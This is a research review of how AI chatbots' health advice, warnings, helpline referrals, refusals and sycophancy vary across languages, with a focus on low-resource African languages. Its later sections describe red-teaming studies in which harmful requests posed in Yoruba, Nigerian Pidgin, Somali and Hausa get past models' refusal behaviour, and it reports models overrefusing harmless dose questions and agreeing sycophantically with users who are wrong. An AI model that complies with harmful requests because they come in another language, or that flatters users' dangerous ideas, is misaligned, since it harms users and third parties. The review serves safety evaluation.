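Basic cautions seem to carry over fairly well across major languages. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) found that caveats and professional advice were among the more consistent parts of health answers, although Turkish answers left out some kinds of content. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese and found almost no disclaimers in either language.

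The urgency of a referral varies more. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times in each of six languages. The model rated the severity between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but its advice on going to an emergency room differed between languages.

| Language | Emergency room, no location given | Emergency room, patient said to be in the US |
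|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Wong concludes that the model infers the patient's country from the language and bases its advice on that country's habits, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco could therefore get advice meant for India. The English rate did fall when the patient was abroad, to 6.7% in Tokyo and zero in Mumbai. But location can't be the whole explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40% to 97% when every patient was in the United States.

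The study covers one model and one set of symptoms, and Wong had no doctors' judgments of which advice was right. A count of referrals would not have shown the difference, because advice to make a doctor's appointment and advice to go to an emergency room are both referrals.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found that the small model Llama 3.2 rated the urgency of the same gas leak differently depending on the language, while human raters broadly agreed across languages.

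In the study closest to the parent's situation, *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues asked six models 12 matched questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. The correct answer to one, about a child with malaria who couldn't drink, was an urgent referral. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful.

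Five of the models were small enough to run offline on ordinary computers, as people might do where connections are poor. Their average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a leading model that the researchers used through Google's Gemini service, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75 and gave no harmful answers in either language. The parent's safety might therefore depend more on which model the phone can reach than on asking in Hausa.

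When prompted in Hausa, one of the small models mostly returned nothing, and another, Llama 3.1, sometimes answered in Swahili, an unrelated language. A judge model that reads Swahili could give an urgent referral in that language a 5 on Reis's scale, even though the parent wouldn't understand it.

The raters disagreed about whether unintelligible or evasive answers to an emergency were harmful. The researchers decided to count failing to convey the urgent advice as a harm. By that rule, 25% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. The unadjusted figure was 38%, against 5% in English. The study had only 128 answers, too few for a reliable rate of emergency referrals alone.

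### Helplines for the wrong country

It is easy to check whether a helpline number works where the user is. Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) tested 29 mental health chatbots with messages from a user at growing risk of suicide. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country, according to Scienceline. Most of the bots gave American numbers, and only just over half gave the right one after being told the user's location, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*.

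Language is a poor guide to which emergency or crisis number a chatbot should give. Lemofouet and colleagues list Nigeria, Niger and Ghana as the main countries for a Hausa assistant, so the fact that a parent writes in Hausa doesn't establish which country's emergency service to name. The choice is even harder in Spanish. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) presents a test in which emotional-support chatbots should name Mexican services such as Línea de la Vida for a user in Mexico and 988, the American crisis line, for a user in the United States. Running such a test once isn't enough, because even the steadiest model's score on one crisis measure varied between 2 and 10 out of 10 when Chacón Sartori repeated the same test.

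In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) had annotators ask ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three mental health questions, including one about crisis resources for suicidal thoughts, in seven languages. They recorded which websites the answers cited. Sites with a national domain from a country where people speak the language, such as .jp for Japanese, made up 38.0% of citations for Japanese and Spanish but 3.3% for Twi and Nepali.

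That measure misses some readable pages, since a Twi page can be on an international site. Counting such pages raised the share for Twi from 2.5% to 37.6%. The measure also overstates how much local help people are offered. Spanish questions most often led to Spanish pages on US government sites, which people in Mexico City can easily read but which may list services they can't call. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the user's location or check phone numbers, so the study can't show how often people would have reached the wrong country's helpline.

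According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, a partner organisation, ThroughLine, supplies helplines based on the user's location. Where a local service exists, this should keep ChatGPT from giving users a helpline for the wrong country, but the person who answers may not speak their language. OpenAI's help page on the subject appeared in English to German users, with a note that no German version was available yet.

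A helpline number that was once correct can also go out of date. The 2025 version of *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how models handle crises, warns that sending someone to a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen their distress. Some people turn to a chatbot because other help seems out of reach. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, 88.6% said chatbots were always or often available, and over half had never tried a helpline.

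### Could the parent follow the referral?

If the chatbot replied in good Hausa, "Take the child to a doctor," the reply would score a 4 on Reis's scale. If the nearest doctor is a day's travel away, the parent has to decide whether the fever justifies the journey, and the reply doesn't help with that.

Routine referrals make the decision harder. In Reis's study, the four models gave 308 answers to low-urgency questions, for which the raters thought online advice was enough as a first step. The published counts imply that at least 177 of those answers explicitly told the person to see a professional. That advice is easy to follow when there is a surgery down the road. For the parent, it could mean lost wages and a long trip with a sick child, and if a chatbot recommends the trip almost every time, the parent can't tell from its advice when the trip is essential.

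Leaving out the referral would also be dangerous. A fever in northern Nigeria may be malaria, and paracetamol might bring the fever down while the malaria got worse. Gabriel and colleagues note that Nigerian guidance requires a test before treatment.

A more useful reply would explain that the child may need a malaria test, list the signs that mean the parent should leave for care immediately, such as the child being unable to drink, and say what to do on the way or until somebody can travel. It could also ask where the parent is and who is nearby, since a community health worker might be able to do the test. Wong also suggests that a chatbot should ask for the user's location before giving such advice. On Reis's scale, "go if the child can't drink" might rank below an unconditional "see a doctor", although it would help this parent more.

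For some problems, there may be no professional within reach. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than one psychiatrist per 500,000 people. Telling someone in despair to "speak to a psychiatrist" would count as a referral in every study here that counts referrals, but for most people in the region the advice would be close to useless.

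## What people do after reading an AI warning

A parent who reads "this may be inaccurate" can understand every word and still give the child the dose in the line above. Researchers don't all measure whether that happens. Suppose a chatbot has given the wrong dose of paracetamol and added that disclaimer. There are four things to measure:

- Noticing: the parent sees or hears the disclaimer.
- Understanding: the parent could explain that the dose might be wrong.
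- Trusting: the parent believes, more or less firmly, that the chatbot is reliable.
- Relying: the parent gives the dose.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. A parent who distrusts chatbots may still give the dose one suggests because the child is crying and nobody else is awake, while a parent who trusts them completely may check the packet out of habit. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, treat checking as a separate step, because someone can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the mistake.

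### Trust can fall while influence stays the same

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared two warnings in a randomized experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw the notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window, and the other saw a series of cards about particular risks, each with an example. Everyone went through the same five health conversations. People who had seen the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the notice. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general ones. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97).

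The lower trust ratings don't show whether the cards would have stopped anyone from using a wrong answer, because nobody in the study had to decide whether to follow one. The study also had no group without a notice, so it can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. The cards appeared one at a time, with a five-second delay and questions about each, and few people with a feverish child would go through all of them.

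Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, measured trust and influence in the same people. They asked 2,610 participants to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to take the user's side. Some saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three:

- The chatbot is AI, not human.
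- It may agree with you even when you are wrong.
- It may agree with you even when you are wrong, and this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered people's trust and made them less inclined to use the chatbot again, but neither much changed how sure people were that they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise.

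The result is a little less decisive than the title suggests. The two stronger banners lowered trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People's belief that they were in the right also fell by 0.08 and 0.09. Those drops could be due to chance, but their confidence intervals reach 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth detecting, so they can't rule out a small benefit. The researchers also asked people what they intended to do but didn't check who later apologised.

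### Counting the wrong answers people follow

A stronger experiment uses questions with known answers and deliberately makes some of the AI's answers wrong. The researchers show the warning to a random half of the participants and count how often each half follows the wrong answers. They also need to count how often people follow the right ones, because a warning that scared everyone away from the chatbot would stop people from following wrong answers but would also lead parents to ignore correct doses.

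Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran this kind of experiment with 400 US adults. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. About half of the advice was wrong, and correct answers earned a small bonus. The researchers counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, since someone who already agreed with it had nothing to decide. They then calculated:

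Appropriate reliance ratio = share of correct advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people followed correct and wrong advice equally often, so they weren't telling them apart.

| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
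| Advice that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer, which asked people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem, was the only change that clearly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). This is some of the best evidence that a disclaimer can help, but the result needs replicating. The test had only two logic questions, the drop in following wrong advice was borderline (p = 0.05), and with dozens of comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance. The disclaimer didn't clearly improve the ratio in a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar. Even on the logic questions, people who saw it followed 44% of the wrong advice.

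Because half the advice in the experiment was wrong, caution also looks more useful than it would be with an accurate chatbot. Highlighting reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 18 percentage points and correct advice by 14, although the second drop could be chance. If people disagreed with the AI 100 times and it was wrong in 50, highlighting would lead them to follow 9 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer correct ones. If it was wrong in only 5, they would follow about 1 fewer wrong answer and 13 fewer correct ones. That could still be worthwhile for medicine doses, where one wrong answer can do a lot of harm, but a developer would have to weigh it for each kind of question.

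### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and all participants could look things up elsewhere. For some, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt.

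People who read AI answers that expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who read answers that expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...") had weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

The improvement in accuracy matters more than the drop in agreement. When an AI is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, people who reject more of its answers at random don't become more accurate, because they reject as many right answers as wrong ones. So these people must have rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. They couldn't have used the AI's doubt to identify the wrong answers, because the researchers had attached it to right and wrong answers alike. The doubt probably made some of them check. "I'm not sure" might therefore help a parent who can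 look up the dose, but do little for one who can't read the packet.

More detailed signals of doubt can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the AI's uncertainty word by word made people agree with it more, but highlighting uncertain words seemed to make them agree less in the logic experiment. Another format led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they relied on the AI's markings instead of checking.

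Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change whether medical students took the chatbot's advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tested them.

Links to sources also seem to help, though only for people who can read the linked pages. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied whether the AI's answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links. It found that explanations could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

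Chatbots may express too little doubt because of how developers train them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced models' overconfidence to the stage of training in which people compare replies, and found that these people were biased against wording that expressed uncertainty.

### The same doubt in another language

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

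The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain. Multiplying that rate by how often people relied on answers that sounded certain gives an estimate of how often someone would rely on a wrong one.

| Language | People relied on certain-sounding replies | GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain | Estimated reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
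| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is a calculation, and nobody observed people following these wrong answers. The error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions, and the people answering the geography questions never saw an actual answer. The English reliance rate is an average across all three bilingual groups, so the gap between 66% and 79% partly reflects differences between the people tested. However, the Japanese speakers themselves relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English.

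The Japanese results are the most useful for anyone translating warnings. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express its level of certainty, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, like "I think" or "maybe". Japanese speakers use such phrases routinely, and the participants gave them less weight than the English equivalents. A faithful translation of "I think it's..." could therefore be a weaker caution than the original, much as "aviso" was a weaker word than "warning".

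English, French, German and Japanese all have plenty of training text, but Rathi and colleagues didn't test any low-resource language. Researchers would need to ask Hausa speakers, for example, whether "I'm not sure" sounds like doubt, politeness or ignorance in Hausa. Rathi and colleagues note one risk that might apply more widely. In earlier work, people relied even more on plain answers, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, than on answers that sounded certain. Models rarely express doubt unless someone prompts them to.

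### When people don't use good advice

People can also finish a chatbot conversation without the correct advice it could have given them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants listed what might be wrong and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search and their own knowledge.

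Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The comparison group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

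In 16 of the 30 conversations examined closely, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but roughly half the time the user's final answer didn't include it. On average the chatbots suggested about two conditions, most of them wrong, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

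The experiment didn't test warnings, and because its models date from 2024, it is weak evidence of how accurate chatbots are today. It is more relevant to how developers should test their warnings, because Bean and colleagues repeated it with AI models playing the patients. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real people, and their scores on each scenario poorly predicted how real people did. A developer who tested Hausa warnings on an AI playing a Hausa-speaking parent could similarly misjudge how real parents would respond.

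### How quickly does a warning wear off?

People tend to pay less attention to a notice each time they see it and nothing bad happens. Psychologists call this habituation, or alarm fatigue when the notice is an alarm or a warning. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of their disclaimer might not last for this reason. Each participant answered only four questions, so nobody saw the disclaimer more than four times, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day would pass that number within a week.

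One suggestion is to change how a disclaimer appears in the conversation, or to show it only when mistakes are especially likely. Changing the wording would conflict with testing a few fixed warnings on real people, so it seems better to keep the tested wording and show it rarely. But that requires knowing when the chatbot is likely to be wrong, which may be hardest in the languages where it makes the most mistakes.

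There is little direct evidence that people become habituated to AI warnings. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people, most of whom had a master's degree, to rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40 out of 5, and placement had no significant effect.

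Todkar argues that people had learned to ignore banners, and that disclaimers can increase trust by making an AI seem honest. The first claim is based on a difference of 0.01 points between the banner and no disclaimer. The second is based on comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The idea is worth testing, but the ratings don't establish it.

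The study is more useful as a lesson about questionnaires. The 3.12 average came from passages with no disclaimer, so people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer they hadn't seen. If Todkar had asked only about passages with disclaimers, an average of 3.3 might have looked like evidence that the disclaimers worked.

None of these experiments followed the same people for weeks, so they don't show how quickly an AI warning wears off. Referrals may wear off faster than disclaimers, since chatbots now include referrals in most answers about health.

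### People who read little, or listen instead

None of the experiments above compared strong readers with weak ones. Zhou and colleagues came closest by comparing people by their knowledge of AI. People who knew less about AI started out trusting chatbots more, and the risk cards lowered their trust more than other people's. That is encouraging, but the test of AI knowledge had only two questions and didn't measure reading. About 55% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the cards took a lot of reading.

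Field studies include less literate people, though they weren't designed to test warnings. *CataractBot* (2024) studied a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions from cataract patients and their companions, and whose answers were later checked by doctors and hospital coordinators. In a study with 49 patients and companions, participants trusted the answers and were willing to wait for the doctors to check them. The researchers concluded that the design could help even people with limited literacy.

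A doctor's check is a very different protection from a disclaimer, because the patient doesn't have to judge whether the answer is right. It's unclear how much patients trusted the software itself rather than the doctors behind it. If they mostly trusted the doctors, we learn little from the result about a parent who asks an ordinary chatbot at night. Patients' willingness to wait for a doctor's check also doesn't show whether they would notice a mistake themselves.

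Another option is to give the chatbot to someone with health training. *ASHABot* (2024) presents a chatbot for community health workers in India. The worker, rather than the parent, then has to understand its cautions and explain them.

*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on fact-checks and warning labels comes from highly literate people online. Most attempts to teach people in South Asia to spot false claims had disappointing results. In the Indian state of Bihar, an hour of in-person training had no effect. A months-long classroom course worked, as did WhatsApp corrections from an organisation that people trusted. These projects dealt with rumours rather than chatbot answers, but a one-line chatbot warning is more like the hour of training than the classroom course or the WhatsApp corrections.

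The same paper describes speech and video as the established ways of getting health information to people who don't read, but none of these studies compared a spoken caution with a written one. A parent who only listens would miss a notice at the bottom of the screen, a highlighted word or a link. They also couldn't glance back at the dose, and might stop listening once they'd heard it, so a spoken warning probably belongs before the dose. A synthetic voice might also read "I'm not sure" in the same steady tone as everything else, which could make the doubt easier to miss.

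Research on medicine labels is the best available guide to how weak readers respond to AI warnings. Like "For external use only", "AI can make mistakes" doesn't tell readers what to do. The disclaimer in the logic experiment did, which may be why it helped, although its instruction to "verify this information" is also fairly abstract.

A rough calculation suggests that weak readers could lose most of a disclaimer's benefit. In the logic experiment, the disclaimer cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 56% to 44%. Suppose that everyone there understood it, that it helps only people who understand it, and that weak readers understand it 28% of the time, as they did the average label in Shreveport. Among weak readers, the share would then fall only from 56% to about 53%. If each person made one decision, an experiment would need more than 3,000 people in each group to reliably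 detect a difference that small. The money would probably be better spent on improving the wording.

A direct test would measure what parents do with a dose that a chatbot gives them. Researchers could give Hausa-speaking parents, including some who can't read, a bottle of coloured water labelled as paracetamol syrup, and play them a chatbot's reply that states a dose. The dose would contradict the label for half of the parents, and a random half of each group would also hear a warning. Parents could ask someone in the next room to read the label aloud. The researchers would record who asked and how much each parent drew into the syringe.

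Such a test would have to show parents wrong doses, so it would need safeguards like those in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India. The researchers used screenshots instead of live chats, partly to avoid giving bad advice to people who were making similar decisions about their own care. Afterwards, they told participants which treatments followed clinical guidelines, and they stayed to answer questions.

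## How refusals differ between languages

When a chatbot tells a parent what dose of a medicine to give and adds a disclaimer, the parent still decides whether to use that dose. A refusal takes that decision away from the parent, so more depends on the model's judgment. The model can err by helping with a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, or by refusing a harmless one, such as a question about a child's dose of paracetamol.

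A single refusal rate can't reveal both mistakes. Suppose three invented models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Model A distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones well and model B does no better than chance, but both refuse half of all requests. Many safety tests report only the first column, where model C scores best even though it is useless. Real models show a milder version of this problem. Those that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, according to earlier benchmarks described in *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in language models.

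In low-resource languages, a third result is common. The model neither helps nor refuses, because it has misunderstood the request or replied with nonsense.

### Calculating the refusal gap

The refusal gap is a simple subtraction:

Refusal gap = share of harmful requests refused in English − share refused in the other language

A positive gap means that the model refuses less often in the other language. It doesn't show what the model did instead.

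*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Yoruba has about 42 million speakers, and Nigerian Pidgin, which mixes English with local languages, is Nigeria's most widely used everyday language. The researchers adapted 172 of the requests from existing English datasets and wrote the other 228 to cover hate speech, harmful instructions, political manipulation and stereotypes as they occur in Nigeria. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. The published rates come from about 120 answers per model in each language.

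OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, a small commercial model from 2024, refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba. Its harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Refusals therefore fell by 46 percentage points while harmful answers rose by 23, so only half of the lost refusals became harmful answers. The other half became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. With 120 answers per language, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in harmful answers is roughly 12 to 34 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

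| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Aya 101 | English | 5% | 60% | 68% |
| Aya 101 | Yoruba | 0% | 25% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 38% | 16% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nigerian Pidgin | 36% | 31% | 68% |

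Aya 101, an open model from the company Cohere, gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English (25% versus 60%), but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. Dividing the harmful answers by the requests it understood gives 88% in English and 89% in Yoruba, so when Aya 101 understood a harmful request, it was about equally likely to give a harmful answer in either language. These figures are approximate because the division assumes that every harmful answer came from a request the model understood, and the annotators didn't always score the answers that way.

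The gap in refusal rates between languages can overstate or understate the difference in harmful answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate was 14 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but it gave no more harmful answers in Yoruba, and possibly fewer. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost as often in Pidgin as in English, but gave nearly twice as many harmful answers in Pidgin.

GPT-4o Mini's comprehension scores look odd, since a model that writes fluent English is unlikely to have misunderstood half of the English requests. The annotators may have marked some of its short refusals as showing no understanding. Such errors would hardly affect the result for Aya 101, because it almost never refused.

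The study also defined harm broadly, including overly positive generalisations about an ethnic group, which are much less dangerous than instructions for hurting somebody. In Pidgin, 44% of requests for stereotypes got a harmful answer, compared with 27% of requests for harmful instructions. None of the four categories covered medical advice, so the study is better evidence about protecting other people than about protecting the user.

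### When the model replies with nonsense

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, had verified the translations. All the models received the same English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted most of the replies into refusals, harmful help and unclear replies, which included gibberish, off-topic text and answers in the wrong language.

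| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Helped in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 93 points |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 78 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 71 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 40 points |

These gaps in refusal rates are very large, but when the models failed to refuse, they mostly produced nonsense. Aya 23 helped with fewer harmful requests in Somali (4%) than in English (17%). Excluding unclear replies, Gemma and Qwen each refused about 86% of the time in Somali.

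Dahir also read the 30 Somali replies that counted as harmful help. Only nine were coherent passages written mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma, the model with the smallest refusal gap.

Dahir tested whether the models were useful in Somali by giving them 50 harmless requests. Gemma was helpful on 32% of them, and the other three were helpful on 2% or fewer. A Somali speaker would presumably give up on Llama 3.1 8B before its failure to refuse became dangerous. The bigger risk is a model that writes Somali well enough to be useful but hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests in it.

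A few refusals could also be lost because the "harmless" instruction was in English. Dahir suggests comparing it with a Somali version and with no instruction.

Larger models understand requests in lower-resource languages much better than smaller ones do. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could identify what the user wanted. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) did so for 99.2% of English requests but only 10% to 48% of requests in four lower-resource languages. The study's other models, which included larger open models and commercial ones, did so for 60% to 95% of requests in those languages.

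The same study looked at replies in Lao and Haitian Creole in which the model did not use the tool it was offered. At least 96.5% of these replies were real refusals among the larger and commercial models, compared with only 54% to 66% among the small models. The researchers note that counting only harmful answers can therefore overstate a weak model's safety.

Small open models are thus a poor guide to the leading chatbots, which most people presumably use. The small models still matter because developers can run them cheaply or offline. Dahir points out that some developers build them into products for African and diaspora users, so the parent in northern Nigeria might get a reply from one without knowing it.

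### How the test itself can create a gap

*LSR* (Faruna, January 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Faruna's choice of requests, scoring method and sample size make the true gap uncertain, though a 50-point gap like the one in Hausa would be alarming in a widely used model.

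The first problem is how to write the same request in two languages. A literal translation keeps the content the same but may sound like nothing a local person would write. A localised prompt is more realistic but can change the content as well as the language. Faruna wrote requests directly in West African languages, and the English versions were shorter and blunter, so some of the gap in refusals might come from the wording. Faruna concludes that language mattered more than wording, but the main comparison changed both at once.

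A better test would present both the blunt and the localised version of each request in English and Hausa. If the model refused both English versions equally often and both Hausa versions less often, the language would be the likely cause. Native speakers would still have to check the translations. In the Hausa experiments by Lemofouet and colleagues, machine translation softened some of the harmful wording, and a model that answers a softened request may not be making a mistake.

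Refusals are also hard to score. Faruna used a program that searched each reply for English phrases such as "I cannot" and counted very short replies as probable refusals. The program would count a longer refusal written entirely in Hausa as help. Faruna acknowledges that this would exaggerate the gap in the languages he wanted to study.

A judge model can recognise refusals in more languages, but it may misread a language it knows poorly. It may also refuse to grade. In the Somali study, Claude declined to classify 34 of the 800 replies, so Dahir labelled them by hand. In a spot check of 74 other replies, Dahir and the judge agreed every time. This suggests the judge can tell refusals from gibberish, but Dahir could see its labels while checking. Only six of the 74 replies were harmful help. Getting all six right is compatible with a true error rate as high as 46%, so the check is weak evidence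 about how well the judge recognises harmful help, where mistakes matter most.

Anyanwu and colleagues used native speakers instead of judge models, which they considered unreliable in African languages. Native speakers are slower and more expensive, and they also disagree with one another. A third person settled these disagreements, which changed 341 scores.

Faruna used only 14 requests per language, so refusal rates of 35% and 55% mean about five and eight refusals. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 14 runs from 13% to 65%. Faruna's ranking of the four languages, from Yoruba down to Igala, therefore depends on a difference of about three refusals. The difference between English and Igala is too large to be chance, but a larger sample wouldn't fix the problems with the wording or the scoring.

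Smaller gaps take much larger tests to detect. If a model refused 95% of harmful requests in English and 90% in Hausa, researchers would need about 430 separate requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

It also helps to check how each study calculates its gap, because the published figure may not match the stated definition. Faruna defines Refusal Centroid Drift as the share of English refusals that disappear in the other language. For Igala, that would be 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The published figure is 0.55, which is the English refusal rate (90%) minus the Igala rate (35%).

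Faruna treats the requests that Gemini didn't refuse as ones it complied with. Anyanwu's results suggest that this is too pessimistic. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash also refused 55% of harmful Yoruba requests, but native speakers judged only 6% of its answers harmful. The two studies used different requests, so Anyanwu's results don't refute Faruna's figures, but they are a reason to treat those figures with caution.

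### Agreeing with a dangerous idea

Suppose the parent writes, "The syrup isn't working, so doubling the dose will bring the fever down faster, won't it?" The parent means no harm, and a refusal wouldn't help much. The model needs to disagree, explain the danger and say what to do. Tests that count refusals of harmful requests don't measure whether it does so.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. They tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities and drug use. The models didn't write anything. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then calculated which reply the model considered more probable:

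Score of a reply = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log P(token *i*, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

A token is a word or part of a word, and *N* is the number of tokens in the reply. Dividing by *N* stops a longer reply from losing just because of its length. The table shows how often the agreeing reply won. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data that developers use to teach models to follow instructions.

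| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Nearly absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models preferred the agreeing reply more often in the nearly absent languages than in the high-resource ones, by 11 to 36 points. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, which Shah and colleagues attribute to training aimed at some of the low-resource languages. Both models did much worse in the languages this training missed.

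The gap was just as large on safety-critical topics (19.8 points for Qwen) as on neutral ones (18.2 points).

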